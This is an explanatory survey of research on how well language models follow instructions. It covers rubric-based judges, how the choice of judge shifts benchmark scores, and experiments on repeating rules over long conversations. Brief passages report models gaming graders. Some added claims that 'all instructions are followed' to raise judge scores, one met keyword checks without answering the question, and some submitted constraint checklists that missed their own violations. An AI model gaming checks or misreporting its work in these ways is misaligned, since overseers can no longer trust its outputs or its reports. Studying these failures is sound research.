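A rubric is a list of yes/no questions written for a particular task, and a model that answers them is usually called a judge. For Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), hired experts wrote 1,645 conversations and a rubric of up to 20 questions for each. The conversations fall into three groups: single messages with six or more instructions, conversations where earlier instructions still apply, and conversations with rules in the system prompt. A judge, o3-mini, checks only the final answer, which passes if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

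One rubric grades answers to a request for hiking trails in the Ozarks. Its seven questions include whether the answer has five to eight hikes, whether they are ordered from shortest to longest, and whether each trail name is in bold, italics and underlined. In the worked example, an answer met the other six requirements but put the names in bold without italics or underlining, so it would score zero. The best model, GPT-5, passed 77.9% of conversations overall and 72.8% of those with system prompts.

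A judge's verdicts are useful only if people would mostly agree with them, so researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave their judge the whole MultiChallenge conversation and general criteria for passing and failing, and its verdicts matched those of human graders about 37% of the time. They then wrote one question for each conversation that a judge could answer from the last reply alone. In one conversation, the user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, so the judge's question is whether any recipe contains nuts. The person who writes the question does the hard part, working out which earlier detail matters, before the judge sees the reply. With such questions, agreement rose to about 94%.

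The human graders passed only about 23% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. The improvement from 37% to 94% is therefore real but less dramatic than it looks. The first judge disagreed with the graders on 63% of answers. At most about 23% can have been good answers that it failed, so at least about 40% were bad answers that it passed.

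He, Li and colleagues report agreement with people as an F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). *P* is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people agree with, and *R* is the share of people's positive verdicts that the judge also reaches. Perfect agreement gives 1. As judges, o3-mini scored 0.723 and Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's own model, scored 0.515. After the researchers trained Maverick for the job, its score rose to 0.728. These scores are moderate for a test whose result depends on every criterion.

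An answer can also sway a judge by claiming to follow the instructions. Meta's researchers saw models add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to their answers during training, apparently because this raised the judge's scores. A program that counts sentences would only have added the remark to its count.

### How much the grader changes the result

MultiChallenge uses GPT-4o as its default judge. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it published scores graded by GPT-4o and scores graded by o3-mini. It did so because it had found that GPT-4o often mis-scored answers and that a reasoning model was more accurate on the samples OpenAI inspected.

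| Model | GPT-4o as judge | o3-mini as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% | +12.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% | +16.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% | +5.3 |

GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o was 10.5 points with the default judge and 6.3 with the other, which is 40% smaller. With the same change of judge, GPT-4.1 nano went from 5.3 points behind GPT-4o mini to 5.5 points ahead. If the default judge were equally harsh to every model, replacing it would raise all the scores by about the same amount, but the changes range from 5 to 16 points. OpenAI used the 10.5-point gain in the launch post's headline and put the figures from the judge it considers more accurate in the appendix.

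The choice of judge sometimes affects comparisons less than this. ComplexIF has a second set of 1,471 tasks with rubrics, and Xu and colleagues graded the same answers with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. A model's score varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge, and by 8.7 at most. Claude gave the highest score to 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 gave the lowest to 13. But the three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 (1 means identical rankings).

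On single criteria, any two of these judges gave the same verdict 94% to 96% of the time. Much of this agreement is expected by chance, because most answers meet most criteria. Two judges that each passed 90% of criteria at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, was between 0.53 and 0.64, which is only moderate. A ranking that averages thousands of verdicts can therefore be trustworthy even if any single verdict is unreliable. The safest approach for a developer deciding whether to add a reminder is to grade the versions with and without it using the same judge, and to read a sample of the verdicts.

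Scores from different years are harder to compare because the people who run a benchmark also improve it. In January 2025, the best MultiChallenge score was 41.4%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scale Labs' *multichallenge update* describes a later leaderboard, with corrected data and a new grading pipeline, where Gemini 3 Pro came first with 65.67%. The Scale Labs ranking now lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 81.95%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70% and Muse Spark at 75.52%, each with a margin of error of four to five points. The newest models are much better than those of early 2025, and Scale reports that instruction retention is one of the two skills that improved most. It isn't clear how much of the 40-point rise comes from the new data and graders, and the margins of error are too wide to say for certain which of the top two models is better.

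### From verdicts to a score

Most of these tests give credit only if an answer meets every requirement, so a model can meet most requirements and still fail many tasks. On ComplexIF's rubric tasks, models met 90.6% of criteria on average but passed 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks.

Grading errors compound in the same way. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, and these errors are independent, an answer that meets all seven of its criteria gets full marks with probability 0.95⁷, so a perfect model would score about 70% on that test.

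All-or-nothing scores also depend on how many criteria each task has. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of AdvancedIF's single-message tasks, which average 7.4 criteria, but 72.8% of those with system prompts, which average 9.8. If criteria failed independently and at the same rate in both groups, the extra criteria would lower the score only to about 83%, so system-prompt rules seem harder in themselves. GPT-5 passed 73.9% of the third group, where earlier instructions still apply. Those tasks average 6.1 criteria, so the number of criteria can't explain its lower score there either.

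How test items are selected also affects scores. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues accepted a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it, and the AdvancedIF experts kept only prompts that had made a model fail. Low scores on such tests are partly a result of this selection, so a 40% score doesn't mean that a model breaks 60% of the rules it is given in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues say their benchmark is biased against the six models they used for the selection.

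Xu and colleagues instead kept a task only if a strong model could satisfy every requirement at least once in eight attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but it may favour the model that made the attempts. For the rubric tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made the attempts, wrote the user's messages, the rubrics and the earlier answers, and was one of the three judges. Claude ranked first on these tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on the program-checked tasks, most of which were filtered using GPT-5.4's attempts. Claude may simply be better at rubric tasks, but this design can't rule out that its roles in creating, filtering and judging them helped it.

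### Are checkable rules the ones developers care about?

One criticism of IFEval and its successors is that they test rules few people need, such as replying without commas. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their rules can seem contrived because they included only those a program can check. Xu and colleagues had Claude produce 10,003 criteria modelled on the human-written ones in AdvancedIF, and fixed programs could check 2,044 of them, about a fifth.

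A program that checks only the rules can also pass a terrible answer. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, a prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, four particular keywords, five uses of "interview" and six highlighted sections. A model trained too heavily on such rules replied by repeating the required words in bold, which can satisfy every check without answering the question. Some tests guard against this. In the version of IFEval that *Jais 2* (2026) describes, an answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language scores zero, however many of the rules it follows.

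The main argument for rules that a program can check is practical. The program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. Detecting a small effect from repeating an instruction requires grading so many answers that few people would attempt it with an expensive, inconsistent judge. A reader can also see why a program failed an answer, whereas people may never agree on whether a reply is "friendly".

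Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of rule test a common skill. Across ComplexIF's 14 models, the rankings on program-checked tasks and rubric tasks had a correlation of 0.92. However, the models satisfied only 37.5% of the program-checked rules, compared with 90.6% of the rubric criteria. A score on contrived rules can therefore help in choosing a model, but it is of little use for predicting how often that model will obey a rule against mentioning support.

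This also limits what such tests can show about repetition. Models that follow one kind of rule well tend to follow the other well too, but a reminder may not help equally with both. It might curb a habit of writing long answers but do little for a model that doesn't recognise a helpline as support.

Using both kinds of grader is a reasonable compromise. In Xu and colleagues' rubric tasks, a program grades every criterion it can decide, and the judge grades the rest. The customer-service developer could do the same by counting sentences with a program and using a judge only for the support rule, after comparing a few dozen of the judge's verdicts with their own.

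## Experiments comparing one statement with repetition

The most direct test of repetition uses VerIFY, a dataset that Robinette and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University. They gave four open models the same conversations with a rule never stated, stated once in the first user message, or included in every user message. Most other experiments on repetition measure whether a model solves a task rather than whether it follows an instruction. Repeating a prompt might help a model find the right refund policy without making it more likely to follow an instruction to explain the policy in two sentences.

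### How VerIFY works

Of VerIFY's 28 rules, 13 concern style, such as answering in two sentences, using bullet points or starting every response with "Indeed". Nine imitate security rules, such as never using a password in an answer, and six ban words such as "hate" or "bomb". In the published examples, the rule begins "For all turns in this conversation", so it explicitly covers later turns.

Each conversation has a scripted history of 9, 24 or 49 trivia questions and answers, followed by a test question. Half the test questions are easy, and the rest invite a violation, for example by asking what colour grass is on a sunny day when the rule bans the word "green". A 50-turn script is only about 4,700 tokens long when the rule appears once.

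Every script comes in three versions. In the first, the earlier answers are unchanged from the trivia dataset, so they obey the rule only by chance. Robinette and colleagues altered these answers so that they all obey the rule in the second version and all break it in the third.

### What repetition changed

This table, from the paper's appendix, gives the percentage of final answers that complied, averaged over the three conversation lengths. Each figure covers 840 answers.

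| Model | Earlier answers | Never stated | Stated once | Every turn | Gain from repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | Unaltered | 35.4 | 54.9 | 66.4 | +11.5 |
| | All break the rule | 12.9 | 35.4 | 53.5 | +18.1 |
| | All obey the rule | 55.2 | 81.0 | 89.8 | +8.8 |
| Llama3 8B | Unaltered | 34.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | +11.0 |
| | All break the rule | 10.5 | 20.8 | 33.7 | +12.9 |
| | All obey the rule | 55.2 | 67.9 | 84.9 | +17.0 |
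| Gemma2 27B | Unaltered | 35.2 | 64.0 | 70.2 | +6.2 |
| | All break the rule | 23.5 | 48.2 | 51.2 | +3.0 |
| | All obey the rule | 49.0 | 69.6 | 74.3 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Unaltered | 35.6 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| | All break the rule | 16.3 | 14.0 | 11.2 | −2.8 |
| | All obey the rule | 54.9 | 65.8 | 63.5 | −2.3 |

For three of the four models, repetition helped in all 27 comparisons, across every kind of history and every conversation length. The comparisons share the same test questions, so they aren't independent, but luck is still unlikely to explain this consistency. The size of each gain is less certain. If the answers were independent, a difference of nearly 5 points could be noise, so two of Gemma2 27B's three gains are individually doubtful, while the two Llama models' gains look too large to be noise.

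Gemma 7B gained nothing from repetition. With unaltered histories, it complied 35.6% of the time without the rule and 37.4% with it, so the rule hardly affected its responses. Repeating an instruction doesn't seem to help when a model barely responds to it.

Whether the earlier answers followed the rule mattered more than how many times the rule appeared. With the rule stated once, replacing a rule-breaking history with a compliant one raised compliance by 46 points for Llama3 70B, 47 for Llama3 8B, 21 for Gemma2 27B and 52 for Gemma 7B. The largest gain from repetition in the table is 18 points. Llama3 70B did slightly better with a compliant history and no rule (55.2%) than with a rule-breaking history and the rule in every message (53.5%). When a customer-service assistant has just written several five-sentence answers, those answers probably reduce compliance more than the distance back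 to the system prompt does.

### What the no-instruction rates do to the scores

In the never-stated column, about a third of answers comply by chance when the history is unaltered. The rate varies widely by rule. For Llama3 70B, it is about 4% for the style rules and 62% for the security and word-avoidance rules, and the other three models have similar rates. Models rarely begin an answer with "Indeed" unless asked to, but most answers on any subject avoid the word "bomb".

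Some test questions also reveal little about whether a model follows a rule. One security rule requires the answer "ACCESS GRANTED" when the user asks who stole the cookie from the cookie jar. One of the harder test questions for this rule asks for the best way to store cookies, and a model that has never seen the rule should pass just by answering the question.

To allow for chance, let *c* be compliance when the rule is never stated and *p* compliance when it is stated. Then (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) is the net share of failures that the instruction fixed. Here are the results for Llama3 70B with unaltered histories:

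| Rules | Never stated | Stated once | Every turn | Failures fixed, once | Failures fixed, every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.4% | 33.3% | 42.6% | 30% | 40% |
| Security and word avoidance | 62.2% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 30% | 66% |

When each rule appeared once, the model scored 73.6% on the security and avoidance rules and 33.3% on the style rules, although the single statement fixed 30% of the failures in both groups. Repetition fixed another 36% of failures for the security and avoidance rules but only another 10% for style.

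This favorable result may not carry over to the company whose assistant must never send customers to support. That is also a rule about avoiding something, but it bans an idea that a model can express in many ways, while VerIFY's avoidance rules ban exact words or letters.

How often a model complies with a rule it was never given also depends on the history. When every earlier answer contains a forbidden word, models tend to copy it, and Llama3 70B's compliance without the instruction on the security and avoidance rules falls from 62% to about 20%. A compliant history raises compliance with style rules, since after dozens of two-sentence answers the model often writes two sentences without having seen the rule. Each score should therefore be compared with the never-stated figure in the same row of the table. By that comparison, repetition helped Llama3 70B most when the earlier answers broke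 the rule.

### Repeated, or just recent?

VerIFY's every-turn condition adds many copies of the rule and also puts one of them in the same message as the test question. A single copy in that last message might have worked nearly as well as 50, but the experiment has no condition with the rule only there. Testing this would have been useful to developers, since it is the difference between 15 extra tokens and thousands.

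The scripts may also understate the effect of repetition in a real conversation, because they gave Llama3 70B the same earlier answers whether the rule appeared once or 50 times. Normally, a reminder at turn 5 makes that turn's answer more likely to comply, and the answer then serves as a good example at turn 6. Since earlier answers have a strong effect, this indirect benefit could be larger than the direct one. The rule-breaking condition would also be rare in practice, because few users would state a rule 49 times to an assistant that ignored it every time.

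All four models date from 2024, and Robinette and colleagues put every rule in a user message, whereas developers usually put rules in the system prompt. Models may follow a rule in the system prompt more reliably even when it is stated only once, especially newer models trained to give developers' messages more authority, and this would leave less for repetition to improve.

### Reminders after a failure

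Robinette and colleagues also tested five ways of changing the prompt after the model breaks a rule. The answers in the conversation history followed the rule until five turns before the test question, where the researchers inserted one that broke it. The model then wrote its own answers for four turns, and the researchers applied a prompt change after each answer that broke the rule.

The remedy that uses the fewest tokens, about 30, repeats the rule in the next user message. A second repeats the rule and explains what was wrong with the answer. A third has a language model rewrite the bad answer and puts the new version into the history. A fourth replaces the whole conversation with a summary followed by the rule. The last combines an explanation, a rewritten answer and a reminder in the next message.

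| Remedy | Gemma 7B | Llama3 8B | Gemma2 27B | Llama3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 61.7% | 46.4% | 80.0% |
| Remind | 63.3% | 65.4% | 77.6% | 84.3% |
| Explain and remind | 63.1% | 65.5% | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| Rewrite the bad answer | 63.6% | 61.2% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| Summarise and remind | 61.0% | 60.0% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| Explain, rewrite and remind | 53.7% | 61.8% | 73.5% | 84.8% |

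A plain reminder improved Gemma2 27B's score by 31 points and the other three models' scores by 4 to 7. Explaining the mistake added at most two points, so it seems hardly worth the extra effort.

Gemma2 27B's large gain needs some caution. Without a remedy, its compliance with the style rules was 84% in 10-turn conversations but 9% at 25 turns and under 2% at 50. If the inserted bad answer caused this collapse, rewriting that answer should have brought compliance back to about 70%, the model's score in the frequency experiment when the whole history complied. Rewriting brought it only to 52.4%, so either the rewrites were poor or something else lowered the scores.

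The paper's headline improvement of up to 79% came from the same model. This is a relative increase, from 46.4% to 83.1%, or 37 percentage points. It required changing the model's attention, which a developer can't do through a commercial API.

Combining the remedies raised Gemma 7B's compliance with the style rules by about 10 points but lowered its compliance with the security and avoidance rules by 14 points, from 63% to 49%. Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to the forbidden words, which the longer correction repeats. To explain that an answer shouldn't have used "bomb", the prompt has to include the word again, and a small model may be more likely to repeat it than to follow the ban. The plain reminder, which includes the word fewer times, left compliance with the security and avoidance rules almost unchanged.

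The combined remedy raised Llama3 70B's compliance with the same rules, so the harm may be limited to weak models. Still, the customer-service company could easily check for it by comparing a reminder that quotes "contact support" with one that says to solve the problem within the chat.

Summarising had a mixed effect for a related reason. It removes all the good answers along with the bad one. Removing the bad answer probably helped Gemma 7B on the avoidance rules, where its compliance rose by 11 points, but compliance with the style rules fell slightly for both Gemma 7B and Llama3 70B.

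### Evidence from newer models

VerIFY compared stating a rule at the start with stating it in every turn, but nobody seems to have published that comparison for the leading models of 2026. The closest substitute is *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The system prompt described a student with ADHD, and each model played that student telling a friend about the school day, writing 14 of the 28 messages in each conversation.

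After every four messages, four models acting as judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, which gave a score from 0 to 54. When only the system prompt stated the persona, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end. Repeating the full description after messages 8, 16 and 24 left it at 13.2. A two-sentence reminder to keep to the system prompt's persona, sent at the same points, left it at 10.9. After the point of the first reminder, full repetition slowed the decline by 35% and the short reminder by 22%.

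So repetition still helped models released in 2026, but it fell far short of solving the problem. Its effect also wore off quickly. Scores held steady in the stretches just after a full repetition (+0.8 points on average) and dropped by 5.2 points in the stretches without one. Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after the next reply, so the model had no lasting copy to refer to. The last reminder also came just before the last measurement, so the final scores were taken at a favorable time for the repeated condition. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of long coding sessions, similarly found that the effect of restating the goal faded towards zero.

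Sending the reminder only after a measured decline worked no better than sending it on a fixed schedule. By the time the score had dropped far enough to trigger a reminder, the conversation already contained poor responses. The triggered reminders were also no less frequent than the scheduled ones.

A more specific correction did much better, slowing the decline by 87%. In this condition, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the intended level of each symptom and wrote a short instruction about whatever was missing. However, that model used the same ratings that produced the final score, so it could target exactly what the judges were measuring. The result is promising for developers who can identify what has gone wrong, but their improvement would probably be smaller.

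A fading persona is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has broken an instruction. A model playing a student may talk about lunch for four messages and show few symptoms without contradicting the persona's description, whereas a five-sentence answer breaks a two-sentence limit.

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested seven models on hard limits, which are closer to the rules developers write. Each model received a research brief with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget, and developed a proposal over six turns while the user asked for more novelty and more components. In one condition, extra turns after turns 2 and 4 brought up the brief again. Kruthof measured the share of proposals that stretched or broke a constraint even though the model could restate the constraints correctly.

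That share fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 93% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed at 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's levels aren't comparable with the others' because a harsher judge scored its proposals and a limit on answer length cut some of them short. But the changes within each model suggest that repeating the brief affects some models and not others.

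Asking a model to check itself helped even less. The prompts in Kruthof's test asked for a final checklist of constraints. In at least 72% of the violations by the five commercial models, the checklist included the broken constraint, but the models never flagged one as broken. Adding "check that you followed all the rules" to every message may mostly just reassure the developer.

In *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of assistants that watch live video, repeating the full task every second worked better than repeating it every five seconds for some models and worse for others. For Qwen3.5 Flash, no kind of reminder improved recall over stating the task once.

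### A reminder at the end of a single prompt

Reminders can also matter within one long message, where other work follows a rule stated at the top. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined IFEval's formatting rules with extra tasks such as trivia, arithmetic and summarising news articles, and tested DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. With an extra task attached, compliance with the formatting rules ranged from 67% to 88%. Adding a heading marked "IMPORTANT" and a closing reminder to follow all the formatting instructions raised it to between 90% and 100%.

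The one-sentence reminder may not account for all of this large gain, because the version with the reminder also had one less task. The original prompts already contained a task, such as writing an essay, and the version with the reminder dropped it, keeping only the rule and the extra task. The models therefore had less to do, and in most conditions their answers were roughly half as long. This probably helps explain why compliance with the reminder was often higher than with the original prompt and no extra task.

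Mittal's second experiment is a cleaner test because it varies only the closing reminder. Across prompts with one to five rules, the reminder raised the share of answers obeying every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. These average gains are small, but they are more believable than the results for individual conditions, which ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. Each condition had only about ten prompts, so changing two answers would move its score by 20 points.

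The reminder in this experiment, "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above", refers to the rules without repeating them. It stays the same length however many rules there are, but the model still has to look them up. Leins and colleagues' full description worked modestly better than a short reminder of this kind, but the advantage wasn't statistically clear for strong or moderate symptoms separately.

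### Repeating the whole prompt

The strongest-looking result in favour of repetition concerns task accuracy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the entire prompt twice. In February and March 2025, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and two tasks of their own. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none.

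A difference counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. If repetition made no difference, luck alone would produce about three or four wins in the 70 tests, and about as many losses. Repetition won 47 tests and lost none, which is well beyond what luck would produce.

The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect of repetition. One task gives the model a list of 50 names and asks for the 25th. Giving the prompt twice raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it from 21% to 97%. Improvements on ordinary multiple-choice questions were smaller, especially when the question came before the answer options. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the benefit came from repeating the content, not from the extra length.

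The benefit of doubling the prompt mostly disappeared when the models were asked to think step by step. The doubled prompt beat the single one in 5 of 28 tests, lost in one and tied in the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues note that a model's reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the question, which makes a second copy in the prompt less useful.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-32B on five text benchmarks. Repeating the question raised the average score by 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly and by 0.7 when it could write out its working first. In the version of the model that reads images, repeating both the image and the question added 1.3 points with direct answers and 1.4 with working. The benefit therefore shrank only for text, where the model can copy the question into its working in a way that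 it can't copy an image.

Many models in late 2026 reason before they answer, so stating a text prompt twice probably does little for their accuracy. Neither paper tested whether repeating a standing instruction helps these models. Each test was a single question with a right answer, and the repeated text was mostly the question. A reasoning model will almost certainly revisit the customer's question in its working, but it may not revisit a standing instruction from 40 turns ago, such as a two-sentence limit.

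Leviathan and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts also told the model to reply with one letter in a set format. If scoring depended on that format, some of the extra correct answers could have come from better compliance with the format instruction. They didn't report accuracy and compliance separately.

### Requirements that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which the user doesn't state everything in the first message. They cut complete task descriptions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two every 15 minutes.

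The models did much worse when they received the same information gradually rather than all at once, so Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating it with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. One adds a final message that lists every requirement. The other repeats all the earlier requirements in each new message. These are the average scores on four tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling other programs and solving maths problems.

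| How the requirements arrive | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with a growing list | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

For GPT-4o, the growing list recovered 18% of the loss from receiving the task in pieces, and the final list recovered 52%. The final list had two advantages that a real developer wouldn't have. The experimenters knew which turn was the last, and the extra message gave the model another attempt at the answer.

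Even so, GPT-4o scored only 76.6 when the complete list came after a conversation, compared with 90.9 when the list was its only message. Its earlier attempts, based on guesses about the missing details, were still in the conversation and could mislead it. VerIFY's rule-breaking histories had a similar effect on compliance, although Laban and colleagues measured whether the final code or answer was correct. When a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with the full requirements may help more than another reminder.

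Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is spread over several turns, though less so in programming. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports an average drop of 36 points across eight models. However, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on code in every multi-turn condition.

The same study suggests that how a requirement is restated matters. Even in a single message, models were 6 points less accurate when given the original task followed by an accepted change than when given the revised task alone. When the change was proposed and then rejected, accuracy fell by 8 points. A growing list that keeps superseded requirements would cause the same problem, so a restatement should probably contain only the current requirements.

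### Instructions above and below a document

For prompts built around a long document, the main evidence is OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 performs best with instructions both before and after the document, and that a single copy works better before it than after. OpenAI doesn't say which tasks it used or whether "better" means more accurate answers or closer adherence to rules. The finding is probably sincere, since OpenAI sells the model and has little to gain from making prompts longer, but without figures we can't tell whether the second copy improves scores by half a point or ten.

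A typical instruction for a document combines a task with a rule, as in "List the billing complaints in at most two sentences." Repeating the instruction below the document could help the model find the complaints, keep to two sentences, or both, and a developer would need to score the two separately to know which.

GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before answering, and Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt helped models of that kind most. Their results also fit OpenAI's preference for placing a single copy of the instructions above the document. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, because the model first processed the options without having seen the question. Similarly, when instructions appear only below a document, the model processes thousands of tokens before reaching them.

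The same OpenAI guide also recommends three "reminders" for coding agents: keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, and plan before acting. OpenAI reports that they raised its internal score on a set of software-repair tasks by close to 20%. Although they are called reminders, OpenAI compared prompts with and without them, so the result doesn't show whether repeating them would help further.

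## How compliance changes with longer conversations and more rules

By turn 50, a customer-service conversation can differ from turn 1 in four ways: the assistant has answered more messages, its context holds more text, more rules are in force, and some rules have replaced others. In real use these tend to change together, so a developer can't tell from a fall in compliance alone what to fix. Shorter answers may help if the problem is the amount of text, but not if the assistant has too many rules.

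### One rule over 50 turns

*SEQUOR* is the most direct test of how long a model keeps following a rule. It has 200 sequences of 50 user messages, and each sequence comes in seven versions that differ only in their rules. The tested model writes all 50 answers. To create the user's messages, a language model invented a day of activities for a persona and the questions that person might ask. Because these messages were written in advance, the simulated user never repeats a rule by complaining about a bad answer.

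The rules come from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations from 2023. A language model extracted users' demands, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and the researchers kept 1,446 of them. Each rule had to make sense for at least 70% of a sample of 100 tasks. Models that weren't given the rule had to break it at least 70% of the time, so that few answers would follow it by chance. Several graders also had to agree on whether answers followed the rule, which removed demands like "Write a creative response."

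The researchers tested ten open models, from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3-235B, and one proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. An answer counted only if it obeyed every rule in force at that turn.

| Rules in the conversation | Average loss from turn 1 to turn 50 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One, from turn 1 | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, all from turn 1 | 38% | 25% |
| One at turn 1, with more added until there are three | 63% | 40% |
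| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The headline loss for a single rule is "more than 11%", which appears to be the best model's loss, since the average is more than twice as large. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether its percentages are points or proportions of the starting score, but one chart plots the change in accuracy between the first and last turns, which suggests points. The difference hardly matters for a single rule. A model that started at 90% would end at 79% if the loss were 11 points and at 80% if it were proportional. With the 63% loss, the same model would do terribly on either reading, ending at 27% or 33%.

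The absolute scores are probably too low. The grader, GPT-oss-120B, wrongly failed 11.5% of answers that other models had written to obey a rule, and it passed only 0.7% of those written to break one. A model that never broke a rule would therefore score about 88% with one rule, and about 69% with three if the grader's errors were independent. Gemini's score of under 60% with three rules at turn 50 is closer to a perfect model's score than it appears. But each turn is graded separately, so wrongly failed answers probably don't explain why scores fall during the conversation.

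*SEQUOR*'s sliding window may have dropped the rule from the longest conversations, which could explain some of the loss. The window can't explain the loss in the mixed version, where every current rule appeared within the previous 15 turns. But the number of rules could grow in that version, so it doesn't isolate the effect of additional turns either.

### Rules that arrive late or change

Adding a new rule in *SEQUOR* lowered compliance at once, partly because each answer then had to pass more checks. In one version, a new rule arrived every five turns, so the third came at turn 11. From then on, compliance was lower than in the version that had all three rules from the start, even though each answer had to pass the same number of checks. By turn 11, the context held ten answers written without the third rule, and VerIFY's results suggest that such answers act as bad examples.

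By contrast, compliance recovered when a rule was replaced. In two versions, a new rule replaced the old one every five or ten turns, and average compliance returned to its turn-1 level each time. So a model can still follow a rule it has just read late in a conversation, which suggests that repeating a rule may help. After a replacement, though, compliance fell faster than it had after the first rule. Distance from the rule can't explain this, because turn 15 is as far from a rule introduced at turn 11 as turn 5 is from one introduced at turn 1.

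An outdated reminder can make models much more likely to follow a rule that the user has already changed. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) had a user revoke or update a rule, for instance by asking for answers to end in "DONE" instead of "END". Given only the conversation, seven models followed the old rule in one of 35 cases. They followed it in 26 of 35 when the researchers added an out-of-date statement of which rule was active, and in none when the statement was correct.

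### Less decline in shorter tests

Compliance seems to change little over the first ten or so turns of a conversation. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found no detectable difference in compliance between conversations of four and ten user messages, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The conversation histories were scripted, though, which may have hidden some decline.

Zhu and Yuan also found no general decline at this length in their main test. They gave seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one standing instruction each and checked whether they followed it at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. The later messages stayed on the same subject and didn't repeat the instruction. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far below the others at 62.4%, but it was already at 64% by turn 3.

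Longer conversations reduced compliance more in a follow-up with three models and 40 scenarios. Between turns 20 and 50, GPT-5.4 fell from 37 successes to 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 19 to 13, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 40 to 38. A separate test of six models, without Gemini, used only rules about numbers, format and logic. The models obeyed the rule in 68 of 72 cases at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50. The drop of three cases between turns 12 and 50 is much smaller than *SEQUOR*'s average loss of 26% and could easily be due to chance.

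Newer models may explain part of the gap, since several of the models tested in *SEQUOR* are small open models from 2025. The rules also differ. Current models seem to lose little compliance over ten turns and sometimes lose more over fifty, with large differences between models.

### Reciting a rule while breaking it

If an assistant writes five sentences at turn 40 and a developer then asks what its rules are, it may well reply that answers must be at most two sentences long. Zhu and Yuan tested how often this happens. After each failure, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model in the copy to list all its active instructions, so the question couldn't serve as a reminder in the original conversation.

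The models failed in 79 of 875 answers, and in 70 of those cases (88.6%) they could recite the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures. The other models could recite the rule in 27 of their 32 failures (84.4%).

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because an answer counted as a failure if it broke the rule or if it didn't properly answer the user's question. A smaller check of 70 answers scored the two separately. Of the 30 answers that failed, 17 had obeyed the rule but handled the question badly, so they don't show a gap between remembering a rule and following it.

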